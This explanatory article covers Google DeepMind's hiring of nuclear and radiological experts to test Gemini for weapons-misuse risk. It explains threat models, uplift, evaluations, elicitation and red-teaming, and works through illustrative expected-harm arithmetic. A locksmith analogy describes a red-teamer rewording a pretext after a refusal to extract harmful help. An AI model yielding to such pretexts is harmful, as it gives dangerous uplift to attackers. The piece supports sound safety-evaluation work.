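# Google DeepMind's search for nuclear and radiological experts to test Gemini for weapons risks

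## Nuclear and radiological weapons, and why AI companies test for them

In October and November 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, advertised for nuclear and radiological experts. The experts would work out how someone might misuse Gemini, Google's family of AI models, to obtain a nuclear or radiological weapon, and write tests to show whether the models could really help. Wilkins (2026), in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists*, reported that the job was on a team for "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and high-yield Explosives". Google DeepMind uses the results of such tests when it decides whether to release a model.

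The team's name is abbreviated as CBRNE. The more common abbreviation, CBRN, leaves out explosives, and AI companies use it for the weapons risks they assess together. These weapons have little in common as technologies, and are grouped largely because governments have long trained, equipped and legislated against them as a set.

### The bomb and the dirty bomb

A nuclear weapon's explosive energy comes from atomic nuclei. In fission, heavy nuclei such as those of uranium or plutonium split, releasing neutrons that split more nuclei. In fusion, light nuclei join. Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, use both, but a fission explosion has to start the fusion. Every nuclear weapon in service therefore depends on fissile material, which can sustain a fission chain reaction.

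A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material, or exposes people to it, without a nuclear explosion. The best-known kind is the dirty bomb, which combines a conventional explosive such as dynamite with radioactive material. According to *Dirty Bombs*, a fact sheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, most such devices would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, and the explosive itself would do more harm than the radioactivity. The likelier results are panic, contaminated property and an expensive clean-up. A nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb, and its radioactive cloud could spread over thousands of square miles.

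*Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), an assessment by the US National Academies, concludes that terrorists are more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear weapon or an "improvised nuclear device", meaning a crude nuclear bomb from outside any state's arsenal. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Commerce and industry routinely use radioactive materials, which the assessment treats as easier to obtain than the materials for a nuclear bomb. It judges the risk to lives from a dirty bomb to be dramatically lower, but the economic consequences to be significant.

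Nuclear and radiological weapons are awkward to group together in tests because their risks differ. A nuclear attack by a terrorist group is improbable but would be catastrophic, while a dirty bomb is more likely and would do most of its damage through fear and cost. A company that tested only whether its model could help with mass killing would have little reason to test for help with dirty bombs.

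### Why material has mattered more than knowledge

The basic physics of fission has been in open textbooks for decades, but only nine states have nuclear weapons, in large part because fissile material is extremely hard to make. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the fissile isotope, and concentrating it takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium is made in reactors and then has to be chemically separated from the spent fuel. Either route takes years of work, usually a government's budget, and large industrial facilities that are difficult to hide. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states which have renounced nuclear weapons keep their civilian material in civilian use. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, credits the wider regime of treaties and controls with holding the number of nuclear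 states to nine.

A group with no state behind it cannot build such plants, so it would have to steal the material or find a supplier. Guards, fences, alarms and computer security protect the material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, published in January 2026 after a year of work with nuclear security experts, describes two principles behind this protection. "Defence in depth" means placing several independent layers of protection around a target, so that no single failure lets an intruder through. The "graded approach" reserves the strictest protection for the most sensitive targets, above all weapons-usable material. Governments have also spent heavily on reducing what could be stolen. Through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, the United States worked with Russia for decades to secure and dismantle weapons left over from the Soviet Union. The National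 Academies say the programme made an important contribution to lowering the risk of nuclear terrorism.

The Frontier Model Forum concludes that the main obstacle for attackers is getting suitable nuclear material, and that a lack of dangerous knowledge matters less. If that is right, a chatbot that explains physics well does not remove the main obstacle, and the forum suggests that it may make more sense to focus on the security of nuclear sites than on the capabilities of AI models. That suggestion suits the forum's funders. Meserole (2026), its executive director, described it to a congressional subcommittee as an industry-supported non-profit with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the premise also has support from outside the industry. The National Academies rank a dirty bomb as a more likely terrorist weapon than a nuclear bomb because its ingredients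 are easier to get.

AI companies still have risks to test for, even though fissile material is hard to obtain. Site security depends partly on keeping information from attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that AI could piece together scattered public facts about a facility, which once took time and expertise. Radiological weapons need no fissile material. The difficulty of stealing that material is an obstacle for non-state groups, but a government with its own reactors and enrichment plants may instead lack skilled people. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites recent research warning that AI may eventually help would-be nuclear states overcome such shortages. It adds that AI may also improve monitoring and verification, so it is not obvious whether AI will do more to help states seeking weapons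 or those trying to stop them.

### Gemini and dual-use physics

Google DeepMind is Google's AI subsidiary. Some of its systems do one scientific job; AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. Its Gemini models are general-purpose. They answer questions, write software, read documents and images, and act as agents, planning and carrying out longer, multi-step tasks with little supervision. The public uses Gemini as a chatbot, and businesses use it through Google's cloud service.

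In *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, the pseudonymous Darth Sahara (2026) wrote that the 90 people who assess Gemini's risks would move from DeepMind to Google's public policy and government relations division from September. In October, the nuclear job was still advertised under DeepMind's name.

Questions about weapons can arise even if nobody trains a model on weapons, because a general-purpose model learns physics from textbooks, papers and code, and much of the physics behind nuclear weapons also has peaceful uses. Such knowledge is usually called "dual-use". Reactor designers and engineers who plan radiation shielding routinely calculate how neutrons travel through matter. Radiation hydrodynamics, one of the fields Wilkins quotes from the listing, describes how very hot matter flows when radiation carries much of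 the energy, and astrophysicists need it to model exploding stars. Magnetohydrodynamics, also in the listing, describes electrically conducting fluids in magnetic fields and applies to solar flares and fusion reactors. The National Ignition Facility in California uses the same lasers for fusion research, astrophysics and maintaining the American nuclear stockpile.

Google has customers and partners in these fields. On 6 October 2026, two weeks before Wilkins's article, Peterson Corio's *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (2026) announced that the power company Constellation would use Gemini across its core operations to plan upgrades to its reactors and increase their output. A year earlier, Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems partners with Google DeepMind* (2025) covered a partnership to simulate and control the plasma (electrically charged gas) inside a fusion machine.

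A model that refused every question about neutrons or plasma would be no use to people with legitimate reasons to ask. It therefore has to answer some questions about the subject and refuse others, even though the two kinds may look alike to a layperson. Deciding which to refuse takes someone who knows the open science and which parts of it would matter to a weapons programme, and few AI researchers have that background.

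### The testers' terms

A harmless example can illustrate five terms that recur in this work. Suppose a company sells an AI tutor for apprentice locksmiths and worries that burglars will use it.

The assessment would begin with a threat model, which sets out who might cause harm, what steps they would take, what stops them now, and where the tutor could help. A burglar has to choose a house, get in, find something worth taking and leave unseen. Working through these steps may show that locks were never the main obstacle, because most burglars fear the neighbours and the alarm more. In that case, even a brilliant lock-picking tutor would barely change the burglary rate. The argument about fissile material follows the same reasoning.

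Uplift is how much the tutor improves a person's chance of causing harm, compared with what they could do without it. If 10 in 100 beginners can open a certain lock after an afternoon with the internet, and 12 in 100 can when they also have the tutor, the uplift is small, even if the tutor sounds learned. If 60 in 100 can open it with the tutor, the uplift is large. A tutor that helped no additional beginners succeed, but halved the time the same 10 needed, would also give some uplift. In the tests behind Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), experts judged the model's help at each stage of a scenario against a short summary of what the internet alone would supply.

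An evaluation is a repeatable test with a way of scoring the answers. The company can give the same test to every new version of the model and see whether the scores rise. *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)*, an earlier Google DeepMind job advertisement, describes the work as "akin to writing exams for students", with models as the candidates. A candidate can pass a written exam and still fail at the practical task, and Google DeepMind describes the kind of knowledge in its multiple-choice questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge probably cannot help much, while a model that has it may or may not be able to.

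A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it can, so testers also work on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. They improve the instructions, supply software or reference material, and run each question many times. If they skip this, a more patient customer may find abilities that the test missed.

In red-teaming, testers work without a fixed set of questions and deliberately try to get harmful help from the model, so that the company finds the weak points before release. In the locksmith example, a tester might claim to be locked out of a house that is not theirs, see how the tutor responds, and change the story if it refuses. This shows how much of the tutor's knowledge a determined stranger can get out of it, whereas an exam measures only what the tutor knows. In practice the two methods overlap, and Google DeepMind's red-teamers also judge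 how much uplift the answers they obtain would give.

### Why biology has had most of the attention

Nuclear weapons are the most destructive in the CBRN group, but most of the published testing concerns biology. The most obvious reason is that a small release of a pathogen could grow into a pandemic, whereas radioactive contamination does not multiply. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks bioweapons as the top concern because pathogens replicate and spread, often before anyone detects them.

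The obstacles also differ. Biology has no equivalent of the enrichment plant, and a novice is held back more by a lack of skill and know-how, which a good tutor might supply. The Frontier Model Forum says that evaluators in biology or chemistry can identify pieces of knowledge that are dangerous in themselves, whereas in the nuclear field it is hard to separate harmful knowledge from the problem of breaking into a guarded site. Much of the information an evaluator would want about nuclear threats and vulnerabilities is also sensitive or classified, and a private company may have no access to it.

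Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have also warned that their own models could be misused to cause biological harm, according to *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Herzog and colleagues cite a 2026 international safety report which found that several laboratories had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons, a finding that does not mention nuclear weapons.

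Google DeepMind's own documents also give more attention to biological and chemical risks than to nuclear ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, the company published scores on outside multiple-choice benchmarks in biology and chemistry, but none on a nuclear benchmark. It also drew on a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work in a biological scenario, with or without help from AI models, and a comparable nuclear trial is hard to imagine. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in the same month as the nuclear listing, has a section on how well safeguards withstand attack. That section has a heading for chemical and biological harm but none for nuclear harm.

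Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on nuclear and radiological matters through red-teaming by experts and evaluations by outside specialists. There are no published nuclear benchmark scores or physical trials to compare with their judgements, so the assessment depends heavily on the questions and scenarios that the specialists devise.

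## What the job listings asked for

On 20 October 2026, Wilkins described Google DeepMind's search for a nuclear expert on the technology site Futurism, crediting an earlier story in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics and linking to an archived copy of the advertisement. Google had therefore posted the job by that date, possibly well before. On 9 November another outlet, RuntimeWire, found a group of related openings live, including one for a radiological expert, but could not verify when Google had posted them.

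The radiological post that RuntimeWire reported was probably a separate vacancy from the nuclear one, because the subjects Wilkins quotes from the nuclear listing concern nuclear explosions, which play no part in a dirty bomb.

### The nuclear expert

Google DeepMind sought "highly qualified physicists and nuclear engineers" for the job of "nuclear subject matter expert". The expert would examine whether the most advanced AI models could assist the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Wilkins, the subjects included fission, fusion and thermonuclear weapons, along with radiation hydrodynamics and magnetohydrodynamics, and the work had to avoid classified and export-controlled information.

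Applicants needed a PhD in a field such as plasma physics or nuclear engineering, or equivalent practical experience. They also had to have worked with a US government laboratory and know the policy on "stockpile stewardship, nonproliferation, arms control, or threat reduction". Stockpile stewardship is the US programme for keeping existing warheads safe and reliable without test explosions. Nonproliferation policy is meant to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, arms control limits the arsenals of states that have them, and threat reduction includes securing nuclear material left over from the Soviet Union.

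These minimum requirements ruled out most physicists. A university researcher who studies plasma for fusion energy would meet the degree requirement but might never have thought about weapons. Someone who has also worked with a government laboratory and followed weapons policy can better judge what Gemini should refuse.

Google DeepMind preferred but did not require experience with AI safety, presumably because it thought a weapons physicist could learn to test a chatbot more easily than an AI researcher could learn weapons physics. Its other preferences were a background in computational modelling, experience at "major laser user facilities", and the ability to design tests around harmless scientific stand-ins for weapons topics. User facilities are laboratories that give outside scientists time on their equipment. Large lasers can briefly produce some of the extreme temperatures and pressures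 found in nuclear explosions, so researchers who publish work from these facilities have practice in discussing closely related physics publicly.

The job was on the CBRNE team, part of a larger group called Responsible Development and Innovation (ReDI). ReDI's specialists run safety tests on models and report the results to the people who decide on releases.

Wilkins gives the salary as $174,000 to $252,000 with a 15 per cent bonus, or about $200,000 to $290,000 in total. That is high pay for a physicist but not for Google DeepMind. In another 2026 listing, the company offered a research scientist $207,000 to $300,000, a target bonus of 20 per cent and shares. The scientist would model risks under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules for handling severe risks from its models. Applicants needed three years of research in AI safety or governance, and their PhD could be in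 economics or philosophy. Google was therefore willing to pay more for general expertise in AI risk than for expertise in nuclear weapons, possibly because AI companies compete harder for AI safety researchers than for weapons physicists.

### The radiological expert and the other openings

A radiological expert would cover dirty bombs and other ways of exposing people to radioactive material. This requires different knowledge from a bomb physicist's, including where hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, how radiation harms people, and what it takes to clean up a contaminated area. The expert would have to judge disruption and cost as well as deaths.

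Besides the radiological post, RuntimeWire found listings for a threat modeller, a computational biologist, a product manager for CBRNE and a research engineer for safety mitigations.

The threat modeller would write the threat models that determine what the scientists test. In July 2026, Google DeepMind had advertised for a senior person to do this. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs site for people who want careers with a large social benefit, listed a London vacancy for a "Threat Modeler Lead" covering CBRNE. About a day later, the board added a "Threat Modelling Lead", also in London, whose title left out explosives though the description included them. The two were probably one vacancy that Google posted twice, once in American spelling and once in British.

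According to AI-generated summaries on the board, the lead would refine the threat models, design evaluations with the research teams, assess the safeguards on highly capable models, and deal with governments and outside experts. The summaries also connect the work to decisions about whether and how to make a model available. The post that RuntimeWire saw in November could have been the same vacancy, still open after four months, or a more junior job under the lead.

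Google DeepMind already had laboratory biologists in mind for ReDI, and the computational biologist would add someone who studies biology through data and software. In 2026 it advertised for a senior virologist with extensive "wet lab" experience, meaning physical work with samples, to develop biological tests for language models. For a principal virologist, it preferred people who had designed red-teaming or threat-modelling schemes and were comfortable enough with code to work with its engineers. A computational biologist might be better placed to judge what happens when someone combines a chatbot with a specialised scientific model. Google DeepMind was worried about that combination in chemistry too. *Chemist (FTC - 12 Month Fixed Term Contract)* listed the risks that arise between general AI and specialist models such as AlphaFold among the chemist's duties.

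A product manager makes sure that the parts of a product are ready at the same time. For CBRNE, that would probably mean having tests, safeguards and approvals in place before a launch. The closest parallel is Google DeepMind's *Product Manager, Cyber Security, DeepMind* (2026), posted on 5 September. Applicants needed eight years in product management or software engineering, and three years of leading technical projects from concept to launch. They could have a degree in life sciences or bioengineering, which is odd for a cyber security job, so Google may have used much the same text for the biological and nuclear side. The salary was $256,000 to $278,000 plus shares, and the bottom of that range is above the top of the nuclear expert's.

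The research engineer would turn the scientists' findings into safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), posted on 7 April for a job in London, divides these into "in-model" mitigations, which change the model itself by training it further on example answers or rewarding good behaviour, and "out-of-model" mitigations, such as logging and monitoring how people use it. The engineer would also measure whether the safeguards work and make sure they still allow beneficial uses.

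The engineer's minimum qualifications were all in software, including five years of programming, so the engineer would depend on the scientists to identify dangerous answers. For example, a software engineer might count it as a success if a new safeguard blocked a question about radiation shielding that a nuclear engineer would recognise as an ordinary safety calculation. In a later version of the listing, Google DeepMind also looked for knowledge of "chain-of-thought monitoring", which means checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

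### The nuclear engineer of 2025

Google DeepMind had advertised a similar job in October 2025, a year before Wilkins's article. It wanted a nuclear engineer in Mountain View, California, to write and run tests that it compared to exams for models. The table compares that listing with Wilkins's account of the 2026 one.

| | Nuclear engineer, October 2025 | Nuclear expert, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
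| Team | ReDI | CBRNE team within ReDI |
| Contract | Fixed term, two years | Length not reported |
| Remit | Radiological and nuclear | Nuclear |
| Degree | PhD in nuclear engineering, nuclear and particle physics, or radiation physics | PhD in a field such as plasma physics or nuclear engineering, or equivalent experience |
| Government laboratory experience | Required of physicists, an advantage for engineers | Required of everyone |
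| Weapons policy | Arms control and nonproliferation desirable | Familiarity with policy required |
| AI safety | Understanding of safety frameworks an advantage | Experience preferred |
| Secret or export-controlled information | Not mentioned | Work must demonstrably avoid it |
| Base salary | $197,000 to $291,000 | $174,000 to $252,000 |
| Bonus | Yes, size not given | 15 per cent |

The 2025 engineering role had much the same duties. The engineer would develop testing methods, help write questions and scenarios, run red-teaming and elicitation studies, and then explain the results to the people deciding on a release. The company would also use the results to plan safeguards and refine its "harm frameworks", its schemes for classifying possible harms.

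The scientific emphasis changed more. In the 2025 listing, Google DeepMind mentioned handling radioactive material, modelling how radiation passes through matter, reactor systems and fissile material. An applicant with that background would know how states and companies make and look after nuclear material, which is where the Frontier Model Forum places the main obstacle for attackers. The fields in the 2026 listing are closer to the physics of the explosion. Google DeepMind could have wanted a weapons physicist to complement an engineer who knew about materials, without having changed its mind about the main obstacle. In the 2025 listing, it had already mentioned nuclear physics as the speciality of a future colleague.

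In 2025 a physicist needed experience at a weapons laboratory or with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. A nuclear engineer could apply without it, although practical experience at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore or Sandia, the three American weapons laboratories, was an advantage. By 2026 every applicant needed to have worked with a government laboratory. This requirement allowed a wider range of experience, because many US government laboratories do no weapons work and applicants could have collaborated with a laboratory without being employed there.

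The advertised base salary was 12 to 13 per cent lower in 2026, which the type of contract may partly explain. Google DeepMind offered the earlier nuclear engineer a bonus and benefits but did not mention shares, and the higher salary might have made up for that. Its chemist, on a one-year contract with shares, would have earned a base salary of $166,000 to $244,000, close to the nuclear expert's. The new post was also open to people without a doctorate, who might accept less.

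### How long Google DeepMind has been hiring for this work

Google DeepMind was already worried about nuclear weapons before it posted the job that Wilkins's article covers, as shown by the 2025 listing and by the nuclear and radiological tests it reported for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The article calls the newer listing odd even by the standards of AI companies, and its headline says the company is "quietly" hiring nuclear physicists, but the company advertised both jobs publicly.

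Google DeepMind had looked for other CBRN recruits before the nuclear engineer. Earlier in 2025, it had advertised for a *Research Engineer, Responsibility (CBRN)* to build both tests and safeguards. Another listing, *Research Engineer, CBRN*, with a deadline of 31 October 2025, was for someone to run such tests before each new model's release and fix the problems they revealed. The company said it was hiring because its models were getting stronger in the physical sciences. It also advertised a two-year post for a virologist in London, *Virologist, 24 Month Fixed Term Contract, UK*.

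The nuclear work may well have grown out of the biological work. In its 2025 advertisement for a nuclear engineer, Google DeepMind asked for people curious about the impact of AI "on biology and Science in general", wording that looks left over from an advertisement for a biologist. It also wanted the engineer to know specialised scientific models, and both of its examples, AlphaFold and Enformer, are biological.

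By 2026 the work was more specialised. In 2025 the company wanted one engineer to cover both nuclear and radiological risks, but a year later it had separate openings for the two. Threat modelling had become a separate job, with a lead, and the CBRNE work was to have its own product manager. The company had added explosives to the remit before the nuclear expert's listing appeared. An undated copy of Google DeepMind's careers page shows the nuclear engineer's post still open beside a new listing for a chemist to work on "CBRNE-related risks". The company has not settled on what the E stands for. Wilkins quotes "high-yield Explosives", whereas the later mitigations listing has "Conventional Explosive".

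The listings show what Google DeepMind wanted, but not whether anyone took the nuclear engineer's job. A two-year contract that began in late 2025 or early 2026 would not have ended by October 2026, so the nuclear expert was not a routine replacement at the end of a term. The company could have been adding a second specialist, replacing someone who left early, or trying again to fill a post for which it had found nobody suitable. The last is plausible because few people have the right background and would want a job questioning a chatbot.

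The size of the CBRNE team is also unknown. Wilkins writes that DeepMind is hiring "a team", but the job title in the listing is singular, and one listing can lead to several hires or none. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* puts Google's whole AI responsibility team at 90 people. That team covers every kind of risk from Gemini, so 90 is only an upper limit on the number of CBRNE specialists in it.

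There is also no sign that a particular test result prompted the search. A worrying result would justify hiring a weapons physicist, but so would the routine need to retest each new model as models get better at physics. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that Anthropic was looking for analysts to keep its AI from helping anyone build a weapon. Since two competitors were hiring for the same risk within a few months, a general rise in concern seems more likely than an alarming discovery about Gemini.

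### Reactors and fusion research

Google also spends money on nuclear energy projects, which are easy to confuse with these jobs. Futurism filed Wilkins's article under "Nuclear Fusion" and "Renewable Energy", among other headings.

The reactor projects exist because data centres use a great deal of electricity. In August 2025, Peterson Corio announced that a new reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would supply 50 megawatts to the grid that powers some of Google's data centres, starting in 2030 (*Our first advanced nuclear reactor project with Kairos Power and Tennessee Valley Authority*, 2025). Kairos Power will build the reactor and sell the electricity to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility. Google also has an agreement with the developer Elementl Power to prepare three American sites for advanced reactors (U.S. Department of Energy, *Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Elementl Power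 Partner to Accelerate Siting*, 2025). Peterson Corio runs Google's data centre energy business, which has no part in testing Gemini for weapons risks.

The fusion work is closer because it takes place inside Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Fusion, DeepMind (Fixed Term Contract)* (2026), posted on 7 July, advertised a job in London for a physicist to simulate and control plasma. Applicants needed five years' experience in fusion or a related field, and the company preferred people who knew magnetic confinement, which uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in place. The job is in DeepMind's Science Program, which can also use the partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems that Nuclear News covered. The physicist would help make fusion power work, while the nuclear expert, who belongs to ReDI, would test what Gemini can tell other people. Some people could apply for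 both jobs, since a plasma physicist could have the right doctorate for either.

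## How a threat model for nuclear misuse is built

Someone has to decide which kinds of misuse to test for before the nuclear expert can start writing tests. *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, describes a four-step safety process that starts with threat modelling, before evaluations, mitigations and monitoring. Isomorphic Labs is a drug discovery company that shares a parent company with Google DeepMind. The document concerns biology, but the two companies present the work as part of a broader approach to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

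Google DeepMind's November 2025 assessment of Gemini 3 Pro outlines the company's CBRN threat modelling but omits the scenarios, presumably because a detailed scenario could help an attacker. The outline and the company's disclosures about biology and cyber attacks give a fair idea of how someone would build a nuclear threat model.

### From actors to ranked scenarios

The modeller begins by choosing the actors. A lone individual, a terrorist group and a government differ in money, skill and patience, so an answer from Gemini that is useless to one could be valuable to another. Google DeepMind wrote its open-ended test questions to cover a range of actors, resources, equipment and intended harms. Its main concern with Gemini 3 Pro was "low to medium resourced" actors, a description that doesn't really fit a government. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, its concern was only a low-resourced actor, according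 to the AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 2026 job listing's mention of nonproliferation and arms control suggests a wider interest, since both fields deal mostly with states.

The threat modeller also has to consider how the actor gets the AI model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers the misuse of both stolen and released models. A thief would avoid the monitoring that applies to customers, but anyone able to steal a frontier model probably already has considerable resources.

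Next, the modeller divides the route to harm into broad stages. For a nuclear weapon, these could be gaining the knowledge, getting the material, building a device and delivering it. A working threat model would probably use finer stages. For cyber attacks, Google DeepMind uses seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions.

For each stage, the modeller asks what stops people now. AI News (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's biological threat modelling aims to identify the actors most likely to attempt misuse and the bottlenecks they face. A bottleneck might be a lack of skill, money or equipment, or the risk of getting caught. A model can provide detailed information about a stage that isn't a bottleneck. In a passage quoted by the AI Agent Index, Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced detailed nuclear and radiological knowledge, but that no Gemini model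 at the time "consistently or completely" enabled progress through the "key bottleneck stages".

The modeller then asks which stages an AI model could make easier than a search engine, a library or a knowledgeable friend already does. The model might explain a subject, find a mistake in someone's calculation, or save weeks of reading. A careful modeller would include the material stage, even though it looks out of a chatbot's reach, because nuclear sites rely partly on computer security. In April 2026, as Herzog and colleagues recount, Anthropic restricted public access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could discover and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities. A nuclear threat modeller would therefore need to talk to the people who test for cyber attacks as well as to physicists.

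Finally, the modeller estimates how much harm the AI model could add in each scenario and ranks the scenarios. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It called the estimates "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data are so scarce, but used them to indicate the scale of the harm and prioritise the scenarios.

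Data are especially scarce for nuclear and radiological attacks. No terrorist group has exploded a nuclear weapon, and there is no known case of anyone setting off a dirty bomb. Radiological accidents can help modellers estimate the harm from a dirty bomb, but not how often someone will try to build one. In 1987, for example, scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source. Four people died, and the authorities checked more than 100,000 for contamination.

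Google DeepMind had better evidence for cyber attacks than for CBRN risks. It studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the previous 15 years, went through each with one or two specialists, and asked what every phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. It did not try to quantify the risks from AI that speeds up AI research, because those scenarios were abstract and had no precedent. It had numbers for CBRN risks but did not much trust them. To improve them, it was seeking a research scientist for its Frontier Safety Framework who would lead "qualitative and quantitative modeling" of severe risks.

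A ranking by expected harm can put a very unlikely disaster above a much more likely but minor event. Anthropic defends its attention to biological weapons this way, calling the risk "low-probability/high-impact". A dirty bomb would rank above a nuclear explosion by likelihood alone, but the order could easily reverse if the ranking used expected deaths. The nuclear expert would then spend more time on nuclear explosions than on dirty bombs.

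### What changed between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

The Gemini 3 Pro assessment followed a recent change of method. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a third version of its framework, under which it began to estimate the additional harm a model might cause in the real world. It had previously concentrated on the model's capabilities in isolation, so expert-level answers about nuclear physics would have been worrying in themselves. Assessors now also have to ask who would use those answers and what else that person would need.

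In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore contains two CBRN assessments, one against the Critical Capability Level and one against the tracked level. The report also has a separate section on CBRN threat modelling before both assessments. For Gemini 3 Pro, CBRN threat modelling took up one paragraph in a passage on all severe risks.

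The lower level could matter more for radiological weapons than for nuclear ones, because a dirty bomb might cause significant but not severe harm. However, Google DeepMind assessed nuclear and radiological risks together with chemical and biological ones in both reports, and the Argon report has no separate threat-modelling section for nuclear or radiological risks.

### Putting numbers on the harm

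A simple formula makes the reasoning explicit:

**expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

An attempt succeeds only if the attacker completes every stage, so the chance of success is itself a product:

**chance of success = knowledge × material × construction × delivery**

Each term in the second line is the probability of completing that stage. Google DeepMind has not said that it uses this exact formula, but any estimate of "additional expected harm" implicitly uses some version of it. The numbers in the table are made up to show the arithmetic.

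| Invented input | Nuclear weapon | Dirty bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 10 |
| Knowledge | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Material | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Construction | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Delivery | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.0005 | 0.025 |
| Deaths per success | 100,000 | 10 |
| **Expected deaths** | **500** | **2.5** |
| **Expected deaths if knowledge rises to 0.9** | **900** | **4.5** |

For the nuclear weapon, multiplying the probabilities of the four stages gives 0.0005, or one success in 2,000 attempts. Ten attempts at 100,000 deaths per success then give 500 expected deaths. This is an average over many imagined sets of ten attempts. In about 99.5 per cent of those sets nobody would die, and in nearly all the others 100,000 people would.

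Now suppose an AI model raises the chance of gaining the knowledge from 0.5 to 0.9 and the other factors stay the same. Expected deaths rise by 80 per cent for both weapons, which means 400 more for the nuclear weapon, for a total of 900, and two more for the dirty bomb, for a total of 4.5.

The nuclear figure is low because fissile material is hard to get. If anyone could get it, so that its probability was 1 instead of 0.01, expected deaths would start at 50,000. But the difficulty of getting material doesn't reduce the relative increase from better knowledge, so AI can still make a difference as long as there is some chance of getting it. A small probability multiplied by 1.8 is still small, but the harm may be large enough for the increase to matter.

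The same arithmetic supports the Frontier Model Forum's suggestion that site security may deserve more attention than AI capabilities. In this example, cutting the chance of getting the material from 1 in 100 to 1 in 180 would cancel the model's effect. Whether better site security is cheaper than better safeguards on Gemini is a practical question, but Google can act directly only on the safeguards.

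A model's effect also depends on how much people already know. Knowledge cannot rise above 1, so if it starts at 0.5, improving it can at most double the expected harm. If it starts at 0.9, the harm can rise by at most about 11 per cent, and if it starts at 0.1, by at most a factor of ten. The same answers could therefore give a novice a great deal of uplift and a trained physicist almost none.

The dirty bomb looks trivial if only deaths are counted. On the invented figures, the chance that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds is roughly 22 per cent, rising to 37 per cent with the model's help. If each success cost $10 billion in clean-up and lost business, another made-up figure, the expected cost would rise from $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion. A company that ranks scenarios has to use its own judgment, rather than a formula, to decide how to compare such sums with lives.

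### When the stages depend on one another

The example treats the stages as independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. This is unlikely to be true of real attackers. A group that can recruit physicists can probably also pay smugglers, and a loner who struggles with the physics is likely to struggle with the other stages too.

Multiplication still works if each probability assumes success at the earlier stages, so the material figure must be the chance that someone who already has the knowledge gets the material. But it is a mistake to multiply averages taken over very different people. Suppose the ten attempts come from ten groups. Five have a 0.9 chance of gaining the knowledge and five have a 0.1 chance, so the average is still 0.5. Five have a 0.018 chance of getting the material and the others 0.002, which keeps that average at 0.01. An AI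 model then raises the less knowledgeable groups' chance of gaining the knowledge to 0.9. How much this increases the overall chance of success depends on which groups are more likely to get the material.

| Who is likelier to get the material (invented) | Expected deaths before | Expected deaths after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten groups have the same chances at every stage | 500 | 900 | 80% |
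| The groups that already have the knowledge | 820 | 900 | 10% |
| The groups that lack the knowledge | 180 | 900 | 400% |

The averages are identical in every row, and the AI model raises average knowledge by the same amount. It adds little danger if the people who gain from it are amateurs who can't get material, but a lot if they have access to material and don't know what to do with it. A threat modeller therefore needs to know who would be using Gemini, which can't be determined from an average score on a physics exam.

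The model might also help at more than one stage. If it raised the chance of successful construction from 0.2 to 0.3, as well as improving knowledge, expected deaths in the original nuclear example would reach 1,350. A chatbot may also increase the number of attempts by making the project look feasible to people who would once have thought it hopeless, though they may also be the most likely to fail or get caught. Even a model that only saves time could let a group make more attempts or leave the police less time to find it.

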